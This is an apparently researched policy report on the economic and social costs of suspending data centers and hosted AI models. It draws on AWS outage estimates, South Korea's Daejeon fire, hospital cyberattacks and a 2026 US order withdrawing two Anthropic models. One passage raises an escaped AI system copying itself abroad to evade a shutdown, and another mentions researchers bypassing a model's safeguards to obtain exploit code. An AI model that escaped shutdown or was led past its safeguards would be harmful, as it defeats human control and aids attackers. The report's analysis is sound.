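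Parametrix estimated that the AWS outage cost US companies $500 million to $650 million, according to Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025). CyberCube, a company that models cyber losses, expected insurers worldwide to pay between $38 million and $581 million, according to Carrier Management (2025). CyberCube's figures cover the whole world but could still be lower than Parametrix's because they include only insured losses. CyberCube made its estimates after the outage had ended, yet the highest was about fifteen times the lowest.

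The October 2025 outage also had effects outside Northern Virginia. Some customers could not sign in to AWS's management website for other regions, and some could not query databases there. AWS had told the European Central Bank during a 2024 consultation that a disruption in one region does not spread to others, according to the bank's *Feedback statement on responses to the public consultation* (2025). A government that suspended one important region could therefore disrupt banks whose own servers were elsewhere.

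### The Lloyd's payments scenario

Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modeled a far larger event, a cyberattack on a major financial payments system. Lloyd's (2023) estimated that the attack would cost the world $3.5 trillion in output over five years, a weighted average of three scenarios of differing severity. The mildest would cost $2.2 trillion and has a 3.32 percent chance of occurring within five years. The most severe would cost $16 trillion and has a 0.12 percent chance.

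Lloyd's estimates a 0.5 percent chance of the middle severity. Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results gives an expected loss of $140 billion, which implies that the middle severity would cost roughly $9 trillion. The average is much closer to the mildest figure because the mildest case accounts for 84 percent of the total probability.

Lloyd's estimates that the United States would lose $1.1 trillion, about twenty times West's estimate for a week without the internet, partly because Lloyd's includes losses in later years. In *Counting the economic cost*, Lloyd's expects the world economy to recover fully by the third year.

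An ordered suspension could do less damage than an attack of this kind. With a few hours' warning, banks could finish settling payments and shut their systems down properly, and their records would be intact when the power returned. After an attack, a bank may have lost some records and may have to check which of the others it can trust before reopening. Six months after the Gulf strikes, AWS announced that it could not restart several of the damaged sites or restore data that customers had stored only in the affected region, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026).

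In other ways a suspension would be worse. In the Lloyd's scenario, disruption starts in the payments system and causes wider losses in industries that cannot operate normally without payments. A national suspension would also stop those industries' own computers. Lloyd's points out that only an extremely sophisticated attack could disrupt all payment mechanisms, because most payment companies run their own software and keep the mechanisms strictly separate. That separation would not help if a government shut down every data center running the software.

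The $140 billion expected loss can't be used to estimate the cost of a suspension either, because it depends on the likelihood of an attack, not the likelihood that a government will order a shutdown.

### What the Treasury found about single firms

The British Treasury has studied smaller events, mainly cyberattacks on individual firms. The UK government's *The Value of Resilience* (2026) includes the accounting firm KPMG's model of losses from ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In the model, a financial firm with annual revenue of £10 billion to £100 billion loses an average of £22.3 million a year. Its median annual loss is zero, but its loss in the worst year out of a hundred is £466 million, so the average is a poor guide to the losses a bank would have to survive.

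The Treasury also compared disruptions across the wider economy. They typically cost a firm 0.2 to 4.6 percent of its annual turnover, but the most severe cost around 16 percent, or 58 days' sales. That is far more than a firm would lose by closing for a week. Firms hit by ransomware may have to rebuild their systems, which they would not normally have to do after an orderly suspension.

Some of the losses in the Treasury's report would not occur if every bank stopped at once. Companies that suffered a major cyber incident lost an average of 9 percent of their shareholder value over the next year, relative to the market. In a national suspension, the whole market would suffer and customers could not move to a working bank. A study of single firms cannot measure the main cost, which would be the business lost because payments had stopped.

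### Whether banks' plans would survive

The Bank of England believes that an outage at one firm does not necessarily threaten financial stability but that simultaneous failures at several firms could, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Treasury Committee letter to bank and building society CEOs* (2025).

Since January 2025, the Treasury has had the power to designate important suppliers as critical third parties, which puts them under financial regulators' oversight. After the October outage, the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee asked why the Treasury had not yet designated Amazon, Computer Weekly reported. The Treasury has since designated Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and oversight began on July 13, 2026, according to *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, published by the Financial Conduct Authority, one of the three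 regulators involved.

The rules for these suppliers cover areas such as supply chains, incident management and the termination of services (Bank of England, 2024). Suppliers must also rehearse their response to "severe but plausible scenarios". Banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans and must recover from disruptions within defined limits.

The European Union has a similar system under its Digital Operational Resilience Act. Before signing a contract with a technology supplier, a bank must assess whether it would depend too heavily on that supplier. It must also have a plan for continuing to operate and test its backups. In November 2025, the EU designated 19 technology firms as critical to finance, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026).

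The ECB's non-binding guide on cloud outsourcing (2025) comes closest to considering a suspension. It warns that a cloud provider can cut off any customer at any time, leaving neither the bank nor another provider able to resume the service. It advises banks to prepare for this and to keep access to the data they would need. They can keep backups with the same provider, with another supplier or on their own premises.

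Some respondents to the 2024 consultation on the guide disputed how extreme a failure banks should plan for. One understood the draft to require plans for losing the services of one or more cloud providers, and asked the ECB to limit this to severe but plausible scenarios. AWS called the likelihood of its own failure "incredibly remote" and argued that EU law does not require banks to use several suppliers. The ECB replied that banks' outsourcing records showed a threat of growing concentration among a few major providers. AWS was referring to bankruptcy and other incidents, but a government could also order a provider with sound finances and working equipment to stop operating.

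The value of a backup depends on where it is and how much the government suspends:

| Location of the backup | One provider stops worldwide | All domestic cloud regions stop | Every domestic data center stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same provider, another domestic region | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Same provider, abroad | Fails | Works | Works, but the domestic payment system is down |
| Another provider, same country | Works | Fails | Fails |
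| Bank's own domestic data center | Works | Works | Fails |
| Another provider, abroad | Works | Works | Works, but the domestic payment system is down |

The table covers the case where the backup can run the bank's services as well as store its data, and where foreign governments have not suspended their own data centers. A bank with a working ledger abroad could show customers their balances and move money between its own accounts, but it could not send money to other banks through a domestic payment system that was switched off. Foreign cloud regions might also run short of capacity if every bank in the country tried to move there on the same day.

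The ECB advises banks to have an exit strategy that leaves enough time to find another provider or bring the work in-house, according to CMS's *ECB issues new guidance on outsourcing cloud services*. An emergency order to suspend data centers might give banks only hours to do either.

Companies may also be reluctant to pay for protection against such an unlikely event. For the Treasury's report, researchers surveyed 101 senior leaders in British retail and hospitality, industries that depend heavily on payments. Nearly half believed that executives in their industry thought their companies already spent too much on resilience.

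## Hospitals and government services

Estimates based on lost revenue miss most of the harm when hospitals and welfare offices lose their computers. Better evidence comes from South Korea, where officials shut down a whole government data center after a battery fire in September 2025 and took 95 days to restore everything. For hospitals, the evidence comes from a faulty software update and cyberattacks, and only part of it concerns harm to patients.

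### The Daejeon shutdown

The National Information Resources Service (NIRS) runs the South Korean government's main data centers. About 40 percent of its roughly 1,600 systems were in the city of Daejeon, and the rest were in Gwangju and Daegu, according to BEST Magazine, a battery trade publication. Each system is one application and its data, such as the resident register or a ministry's website.

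On September 26, workers were moving lithium-ion batteries from a fifth-floor server room to the basement, where a fire would do less damage. One of the batteries caught fire at about 8:15 p.m. According to an official review, the National AI Strategy Committee's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), staff cut the power to that room at 11:02 p.m. and shut down all the center's systems between 2:50 and 6:20 the next morning. Firefighters did not fully extinguish the fire until 6 p.m. that day.

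The government first counted 647 systems offline. The fire had destroyed 96 of them, and officials had switched off the other 551, about 85 percent of the total, as a precaution. Vice Interior Minister Kim Minjae told reporters that the cooling system had stopped working properly and the servers might have overheated, The Asia Business Daily reported. The officials had little choice, but like a government ordering a suspension, they turned off working computers to avoid a greater loss.

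The count of 647 was too low because the system NIRS used to keep track of the others had also gone down. When engineers restored it in October, the total rose to 709, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*. For almost two weeks, the government had not known exactly how many of its systems were off. If the fire destroyed only the original 96, officials had switched off the other 613.

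### What stopped, and what people did instead

South Koreans lost access to Government24, the portal where they obtain official certificates, and to postal banking, welfare websites and the national petition site. Private banks had working computers but could not check customers' identities against government records, so people had trouble opening accounts on their phones. The Korea Times' *Citizens brace for prolonged disruptions after blaze knocks out gov't data center* quotes one person who postponed a moving contract because it required a registration document from Government24.

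The outage also affected emergency services. South Koreans call 119 for an ambulance or the fire service, and a separate system lets them send text, photos and video. The Asia Business Daily (2025) reported that this system was among the 47 that engineers had restored by the morning of September 29. The servers that direct people to emergency medical care belonged to a separate organization, the Central Emergency Medical Center, and kept running throughout.

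Officials replaced some services with manual work. Online matching of donated organs to patients stopped, so staff allocated organs by hand according to urgency. Families phoned individual crematoriums to book cremations, and people applied for welfare in person or by phone or fax. The Asia Business Daily's *Organ Transplant Management System Down, Emergency Allocations Handled Manually* reports that the government had paid most welfare benefits on September 25, the day before the fire. If the batteries had caught fire two days earlier, many households might have missed a payment just before Chuseok, one of the country's main holidays.

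Travelers arriving in South Korea could not enter their Korean address in the electronic arrival form, so immigration officers entered it for them until September 29, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Korea’s E-Arrival Card System Fully Operational* (2025). The ministry also issued immigration certificates at its local offices and waived the fee. The interior ministry told agencies to extend deadlines for taxes and documents.

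Other services had no substitute. The national procurement system, which public bodies use to buy everything from stationery to construction work, stopped all bids and orders. According to a notice in Asendia's *Rep. of Korea* (2025), Korea Post had cleared its delivery delays by October 17 but still had no tracking data for international mail sent between June 23 and September 26. It could not trace parcels that went missing from that period.

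### Tracking disease without the national system

The outage also stopped the national system that doctors and laboratories use to report infectious diseases. The system stayed offline for 32 days, until October 28. The Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency maintained reporting by sorting diseases by urgency.

Doctors reported the most dangerous infections, such as viral hemorrhagic fevers, by telephone to a 24-hour call center. For diseases that the law requires doctors to report within a day, such as measles and typhoid, the agency built an online form within 24 hours of the outage. Hospitals and clinics phoned or faxed their cases to local health centers, whose staff filled in the form. For diseases that only selected clinics monitor, such as influenza, those clinics uploaded a weekly spreadsheet.

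After the national system returned, local health centers entered the official reports they had received during the outage, and the agency compared these with the temporary forms. The forms had recorded 3,913 cases of the main diseases, about 95 percent of the 4,098 in the official records. The largest gaps were in chickenpox (1,663 cases against 1,772) and hepatitis C (350 against 401), probably because laboratories confirmed some cases later.

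The agency also reported a correlation of 0.99 between the two sets, but this mainly shows that diseases with many cases in one set also had many in the other. It does not show whether the reports arrived in time to stop an outbreak, and the agency had no formal measure of response times.

The number of cases was also small, at about 130 a day for some 260 local health centers. A pandemic could have overwhelmed the same arrangement. The substitute forms depended on data centers too, because the agency used Google Forms and Naver Forms, from a South Korean internet company. If the government had suspended every data center in the country, it would have lost any form hosted there. The agency had already judged that it couldn't collect all the reports by telephone and fax.

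### Why recovery took 95 days

The government's counts, which The Asia Business Daily published during the recovery, show that half of the systems were still down after almost three weeks:

| Date in 2025 | Systems restored | Official total | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 29 | 47 | 647 | 7.3% |
| October 8 | 167 | 647 | 25.8% |
| October 9 | 193 | 709 | 27.2% |
| October 17 | 357 | 709 | 50.4% |
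| October 31 | 631 | 709 | 89.0% |
| November 14 | 696 | 709 | 98.2% |
| December 30 | 709 | 709 | 100% |

Fire damage explains only part of the delay. The fifth floor held 330 of the original 647 systems, and engineers had to clean soot from rooms that had not burned before restoring power to them. The other 317 were on lower floors, but by October 8 engineers had restored only 167 systems in the whole building, so at least 150 on the lower floors were still down.

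Interior Minister Yun Ho-jung explained in The Asia Business Daily's *Government Network Restoration Rate at 25.8%... 167 Systems Recovered* (2025) that many systems on the fourth floor worked together with systems on the fifth. Processing a welfare application, for example, may require looking up a person's address in another agency's records, and neither office can finish the case until both systems work.

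Poor planning caused further delay. South Korea's state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, found that NIRS had not set target recovery times for different kinds of system. Engineers started with the worst-damaged rooms instead of the most important services. Of the 58 systems that most needed a quick recovery, 12 took more than three weeks to restore, according to Financial News' *BAI* (2026).

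The government relied heavily on the number of users to rank its systems, so a system that few people used could receive a low grade even if lives depended on it. Han (2026), in *국정자원 화재 재발 막는다…공공 정보시스템 등급 전면 개편*, reports that engineers restored some important systems late for this reason.

Only 28 of the 647 systems, or 4.3 percent, had server disaster recovery, meaning standby servers at another site that could take over. Another 19 had storage disaster recovery, which copies the data but leaves engineers to find and set up new servers. None of the 96 destroyed systems had standby servers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025).

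Most of the destroyed systems had ordinary backups. The exception was G-Drive, where civil servants stored their working documents. NIRS had considered it too large to back up, and about 191,000 people at 74 agencies lost the files they had saved there. An orderly suspension would make such files unavailable only until the suspension ended.

Standby servers are expensive. For 2026, the government planned to spend 212 billion won on running 13 systems in two places at once and 94 billion won on copying the data of 121 others. That is about 16 billion won per system for the first group and less than 1 billion won per system for the second. Some of the difference is probably due to the size of the systems, but the cost helps explain why a government with thousands of systems would leave most without a standby.

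### The cost of the outage

NIRS estimated the damage at 59.7 billion won, about $44 million, or 107 billion won if it had to replace everything at current prices. The state auditor asked the Korean Association for Public Administration for a separate estimate, which came to 351.1 billion won. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) explains that the higher figure includes social costs, which suggests that most of the loss fell on people and organizations outside the data center.

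At the same exchange rate, the auditor's figure for the whole 95 days is about $260 million, or roughly $5 per resident. Tagat and colleagues estimated that a single day of an internet shutdown costs more than $86 per person. Much of the difference is probably because South Korea's private companies kept their own computers and internet connections. The estimate of social costs also depends on how analysts value things such as a morning spent waiting for a certificate.

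The government spent more than its first estimate of the losses. It took 178.2 billion won from reserve funds for repairs, new equipment and labor. For 2026, parliament approved another 392.4 billion won for recovery equipment, better backups and a gradual move out of the Daejeon building, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. Much of that money pays for improvements the government had put off, so counting it all as damage would overstate the cost of the outage.

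### What stops in a hospital

When a hospital loses its servers but not its electricity, the difficulty is getting information to the people who need it. Suppose a man arrives at the emergency department with chest pain and is too confused to answer questions:

1. The doctor opens his electronic record to look for allergies, earlier illnesses and current medicines. Without it, she may not know that he takes a blood thinner.
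2. A nurse takes a blood sample. The laboratory's machines can still test it, but staff have to label the tube by hand and phone the result to the right ward. Normally a computer matches the tube's barcode to the patient and sends the result.
3. A scanner takes pictures of his chest and can often show them on its own screen. A specialist in another building cannot open them, and nobody can compare them with his earlier scans.
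4. The doctor prescribes a medicine on paper. The prescribing program would have warned her if it was dangerous to combine with his blood thinner, but now the doctor or the pharmacist has to notice.

Staff can do each of these tasks by hand for one patient, but there are too many patients to do them for everyone. If a laboratory produces 4,000 results a day and each takes two minutes to phone through, the calls take 133 hours, or a full shift for about 17 people. A hospital working on paper therefore has to limit itself to urgent tests and send some patients elsewhere.

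A suspension's effect on a hospital would depend partly on where its servers are. A hospital with servers in its own basement could keep using its records if the order covered only commercial cloud regions. If the order covered every data center, officials would have to decide whether the basement counted as one. Many hospitals would not benefit from an exemption for such basements, because health care relies especially heavily on cloud services.

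### Hospital disruption in the CrowdStrike failure

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. Data centers still had power and network connections, but many hospitals lost systems at the same time and without warning.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* measured the outage's effect on American hospitals by checking whether their computers responded over the internet. One kind of scan checked hospitals' internet addresses, and the other checked the connections that let outside programs request patient records. The scans detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals with data, or 34 percent.

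The address scans alone found 460 of these hospitals, the record scans alone found 206, and both found only 93. Each method missed many disrupted hospitals that the other found, so the two together probably missed some as well. Neither could detect failures in internal systems that do not answer requests from the internet, such as a ward's medicine cabinet.

Of the services whose recovery time the researchers could measure, 58 percent returned within six hours and about 8 percent were down for more than 48 hours. The study identified 1,098 separate services that had failed, but this count does not measure harm to patients. Losing a hospital's website for an hour would have very different consequences from losing its laboratory results for two days.

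### Measured harm to patients

Ransomware attacks provide better evidence about long outages, because hospitals often disconnect or lose most of their systems for weeks. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* cites an average of more than 24 days on downtime procedures and an average cost of $10 million after a successful attack.

Many accounts of these attacks measure only delay. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*, a paper for the staff who run heart-lung machines, reports that the WannaCry attack of 2017 affected 50 British hospitals, led to almost 20,000 canceled appointments, and cost £92 million. Some of those patients may have become sicker while they waited, but others would have lost only time, and the number of cancellations doesn't show how many were in each group.

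The health economists Hannah Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay measured deaths directly by matching ransomware attacks on American hospitals to claims from Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers people over 65. The number of patients treated fell 17 to 25 percent in the first week of an attack and recovered within about three weeks. Among patients already in the hospital when an attack began, in-hospital deaths rose 35 to 41 percent. If 3 in every 100 such patients would normally die, that increase would raise the number to about 4.

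The researchers looked at patients admitted before the attack because an attack cannot affect who has already been admitted. Once an attack begins, ambulances may take some people to other hospitals, and those who still come may be unusually ill, so a higher death rate among new arrivals could simply reflect the change in patients. However, the estimate covers mostly older patients, at hospitals that criminals managed to break into.

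In June 2024, criminals disabled the computers of Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals and family doctors in southeast London. Without this one service, the two hospital groups most affected postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. Their doctors could still examine patients, but many operations are unsafe without fast blood tests.

The London hospitals also struggled to match donated blood to patients as quickly as usual, so they relied more on type O blood, which almost anyone can receive, and the health service appealed for more donors. A year later, King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several factors. This is strong evidence that a delay contributed to a death, but it came from a detailed review of one case. Investigators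 could have missed other such deaths, especially among people whose illness got worse months after a postponed appointment.

These results are difficult to apply to a national suspension. In London and in the American attacks, hospitals could transfer patients or send samples to places with working computers. A suspension that covered every hospital's servers would remove that option, so deaths could rise by more than the American study found. But a suspension of a day or two could do less harm than an attack that lasts weeks, particularly if staff had time to prepare.

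### How long paper would last

After the fire, South Korean officials regraded 15,033 public systems according to how much an interruption would affect people's lives. Their grades are a useful guide to which services can wait. The target times below come from the AI Strategy Committee's February plan, and Han reports the number of systems in each grade:

| Grade | Example | Target recovery time | Number of systems |
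|---|---|---|---|
| National core | Resident register | Up to 1 hour | 73 |
| Essential to the public | Welfare applications | 3 to 12 hours | 157 |
| Important to administration | Government documents | 1 to 5 days | 671 |
| General | Agency websites and staff messaging | None; offsite backup only | 14,132 |

The lowest grade contains 94 percent of the systems. Officials evidently believe the country could manage for days without any one of them, though this does not mean it could manage without all of them at once. The targets are engineering goals, and nobody has tested how much harm results when a service misses its target. The February plan listed the disease reporting system as essential to the public, and the August review raised it to national core, even though the country had just spent a month using substitutes for it.

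The Korean experience suggests that paper and telephones work longest for services with few cases, such as organ matching and cremation bookings, where staff can decide each case separately. A country could probably continue both for weeks, with more mistakes and much more work. Officials can also extend the deadlines for taxes and many licenses, which does the public little harm if the suspension is short.

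A welfare office can accept new applications on paper for weeks, but it cannot easily pay millions of existing claimants without a current list and a working bank. If the suspension begins just after a payment, the next one may not be due for a month, but if it begins the day before a payment, people with no savings could run out of food within the week.

Emergency calls can tolerate the least delay. A dispatcher with a telephone, a radio and a paper map can still send an ambulance, but would take longer to find the caller and the nearest crew. In a large city, calls could back up within hours. Telephone networks also depend on computers, and if the suspension covered those computers, many people could not call at all.

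Hospitals have worked on paper for several weeks after cyberattacks, but they treated fewer patients. During a suspension, they could probably continue basic bedside care for weeks. Planned surgery, cancer treatment and other care that depends on scans or frequent blood tests would begin to suffer within a day or two. Once the computers returned, staff would still have to enter the records they had kept on paper. After an outage in South Korea, local health centers had three weeks to enter the disease reports they had collected during it.

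### What notice would change

With a day's notice, a hospital could print each patient's medicines, allergies and recent test results. It could postpone operations, send home patients who are well enough and bring in extra staff to carry messages. Hospitals already do some of this when they take their records offline for a software upgrade, usually at night and for a few hours. A welfare agency could pay benefits early, as South Korea's had done by chance.

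Practicing for outages would also help. South Korea's state nuclear power company, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, tests its standby system by cutting all power to its headquarters without warning staff. It aims to restore services within four hours. A company representative told the AI Strategy Committee that such drills depend on the chief executive's support, because they interrupt real work.

A planned suspension would also make the restart easier. The cooling system would be working, the servers would be free of soot, and officials could choose in advance which services to restore first. However, restarting a large site would still take time. Engineers in Daejeon began restarting systems at 8 p.m. on September 28 and had 73 running by 4 p.m. the next day, less than four an hour. At that rate, restoring all 647 would have taken more than a week. They may have begun with the easiest systems,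 in which case the rest would have taken longer.

But a national suspension would remove the alternatives that made the Korean outage bearable. Civil servants who lost their email used private messaging apps, and the disease agency used commercial web forms. The government moved some destroyed systems to its center in Daegu, which the fire had not affected. If the same order covered the messaging companies, the form providers and the Daegu center, none of these alternatives would be available unless the government granted exemptions.

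The government might also be unable to give notice. A day's warning could give hospitals time to print their records, but it could also give an escaped AI system time to copy itself to computers in another country. Officials would have to weigh the harm to patients from an immediate shutdown against the risk that a later one would fail.

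## Firms that depend on hosted AI models

Many companies rely on hosted AI models as well as the ordinary servers that hospitals and welfare offices mainly use. A government can suspend these models while records and payment systems keep running. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that a US order had forced the company to withdraw two models from every customer. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. Researchers have measured how both events affected people's work, although users could switch to other models each time.

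### How a firm comes to depend on a model

The simplest use of a hosted model is chat, where an employee types a question into a website or app. If the model becomes unavailable, the employee notices at once and can try another way of doing the task.

A programmer describes a change to a coding agent, which reads the project's files, edits them, runs tests and tries again if the tests fail. Each step needs a new answer from the provider's servers, so if the servers stop, the agent stops partway through the job. By February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was writing about 4 percent of the code changes on GitHub, the main website for sharing software projects, according to METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do.

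A firm can also build a model into its software. An insurer's software might send each incoming letter to a hosted model, which returns the policy number and the amount claimed. Another program uses those details to open a case. Customers and most employees never see the model. If the model became unavailable, letters would pile up, and the insurer might no longer employ enough people to read them.

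A firm can depend on a model without knowing it, because a supplier chose the model. Anthropic has announced agreements with two large IT companies, Tata Consultancy Services and DXC, to build Claude into systems for banks, airlines, health care and the public sector. Some suppliers also switch between models automatically. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) describes automatic switching as a standard feature of platforms for software developers. If a bank asked its suppliers which models they use, their answers could be out of date a month later.

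Employees may also use AI without telling their employer. In mid-2026, 55 percent of British workers reported using it for work or education, but only 35 percent of firms with at least 10 employees reported using it, according to Britain's statistics office, the ONS. Large firms were much more likely than small ones to be unsure how much they used it.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 percent of U.S. businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. The share was 37 percent among firms with 250 or more employees. By sector, it was 39.7 percent in information, 33.9 percent in finance and insurance, and about 14 percent in retail. The national figure is 32 percent when each firm is weighted by its number of employees, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging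 National AI Adoption Rate* (2026).

Figures for firms' overall use of AI include kinds other than hosted language models. The ONS found that only 18 percent of British firms with at least 10 employees used language models. Of the firms that used any AI, 10 percent used it extensively, which is about 3.5 percent of all firms of that size. Surveys of senior executives put the use of any AI much higher, at 71 percent of British firms and 78 percent of American ones. None of these figures measures how much work would stop if the models became unavailable.

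### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organizations could use it, to defend computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license before Anthropic could give either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The restriction applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees.

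The order took effect immediately. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. With that threat, and no way to check users' nationality, Anthropic would have taken a serious risk by letting even a few foreign users through. Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute. The script got a reply just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern time and, a minute later, an error message recommending an older model, Opus 4.8. The worldwide withdrawal had taken less than five hours.

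The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government issued its order after learning of this report.

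Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It tested older and weaker models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could write the same exploit code, though it had an interest in that result. It also argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt the release of new frontier models, because no company could make its safeguards perfect. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process.

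The government moved quickly partly because few people had to agree. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of the Commerce bureau that runs export controls told Congress the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Lawyers still disagree about whether answering a foreign user's question counts as an export, according to the Harvard Law Review. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) describes an open letter, published on June 14, in which security researchers and others asked the government to reconsider.

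On June 26, the government let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on both models four days later, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick said the decision followed an evaluation of "diversion risks", or the risks of a product reaching people who are not supposed to have it.

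Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about bypasses and more joint research. The new filter also blocks more of users' harmless requests during ordinary programming and sends them to Opus 4.8 instead.

The case is a weak test of what a firm would lose if its main model disappeared. Both models were three days old, so few companies could have built products around them. Anthropic's other models were unaffected, including Opus 4.8, which many firms were already using. Among companies that use Ramp, a corporate card provider, Opus 4.8 accounted for 28 percent of spending on Anthropic's models in July, after Fable 5 had returned, according to billing data cited by Willison (2026).

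### What happened to programmers' work

In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) measured the suspension's effect on 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days by looking at their pull requests on GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it makes the change part of the project.

The programmers switched almost immediately from Fable 5, mostly to Opus 4.8. Before the suspension, 82.3 percent of their pull requests that credited Claude listed Fable 5 as the model. During the suspension, 0.9 percent listed Fable 5 and 74.6 percent listed Opus 4.8. In the two weeks after Fable 5 returned, only 26.9 percent listed it.

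Hua compared the share of pull requests merged within seven days when Fable 5 was available and when it was not. To allow for other changes over the same weeks, she subtracted the change among 8,908 programmers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5:

effect = change among Fable 5 users − change among other programmers

Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.4 to +4.3, which is compatible with no effect, a small benefit or a small harm. One of Hua's alternative calculations found a statistically significant benefit of 3.6 points. Fable 5 users opened slightly more pull requests per day during the suspension (5.0) than before the model's release (4.8).

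The merge rate could hardly have shown a large benefit, because these programmers were already merging 92.7 percent of their pull requests before Fable 5 came out. In a sample of 2,019, the programmers who opened the merged requests had merged 95 percent of them themselves. A programmer who spent an extra hour fixing a weaker model's mistakes would look just as productive by this measure. The study also cannot show what would have happened without Opus 4.8.

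### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 over privacy concerns. Access returned on April 28, after OpenAI had responded to those concerns. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) estimated that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50 percent over the first two business days of the block.

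That figure covers only software releases, the finished versions that programmers publish for others to use. Among users who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points from its usual level of about 2.4 percent. Broader measures of their work showed no statistically significant decline, and releases recovered within days. The economists suspected that people had lost time looking for ways around the ban.

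A year later they replaced that paper with a larger study of more than 36,000 users, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky 2024). They found no systematic effect on experienced programmers' overall output, though these programmers did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the two business days after the ban. Before the ban, they may have been losing time to answers they could not tell were wrong, which was probably a worse problem with the models of 2023.

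Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied the same ban in *Beyond Code* and reached a different conclusion. From data on 88,022 GitHub users, they estimated that access to ChatGPT raised programmers' productivity by 6.4 percent. If so, losing it would reduce their output by about 6 percent. Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at only four working days after the ban, so they could have missed an effect that took longer to appear.

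Financial analysts in Italy also issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same company, according to *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues. This is fairly good evidence that the ban affected their work, because news about a company would affect both groups. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, also by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, found that shares in the Italian firms most exposed to generative AI underperformed by around 9 percent. That is far too much for four weeks without ChatGPT to explain alone. If a company is worth 15 years of profit, 9 percent of its value is more than 16 months of profit. Investors may have feared a much longer ban, or something else may have hurt the same firms.

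Throughout Italy's ban on ChatGPT, Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for writing code, and reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. The evidence from 2023 therefore also comes from people who had alternatives. These people had started using the tools only months earlier.

### Working without any model

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of only ten people in South Korea, all heavy users of language models, who agreed to avoid every such model for four working days and keep a diary. Some put tasks off until the study ended. Others accepted lower standards, rearranged their schedules or worked overtime. Several were reluctant to ask colleagues for help because they didn't want to be a burden, although two found human advice more useful than a model's.

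Six of the ten participants were students, and one said she would not have taken part if a programming assignment had been due that week, so the study probably left out some of the people who would have struggled most. Delaying a task for four days may also do little harm, while delaying it for a month could mean losing a client.

METR had trouble running a larger experiment because programmers did not want to work without AI, according to *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026). Their reluctance suggests that working without AI has become unusual, though they might still manage without it in an emergency.

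Slower programming would not immediately reduce the amount of finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) that AI has increased the amount of code people write much more than the number of products they release, because people still have to do other parts of the work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so a 10 percent rise in the price of AI relative to human work would reduce firms' use of AI relative to human work by only about 2.5 percent.

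With an elasticity that low, output falls faster as a shortage of AI deepens. In a standard production formula where AI has a weight of 10 percent, an invented figure, halving the AI available reduces output by 16 percent, but removing 90 percent of it reduces output by 79 percent. Under the same formula, removing all of it reduces output to zero. That is clearly wrong, since people wrote software long before they had AI, so the estimate can be used for a shortage but not for a complete suspension.

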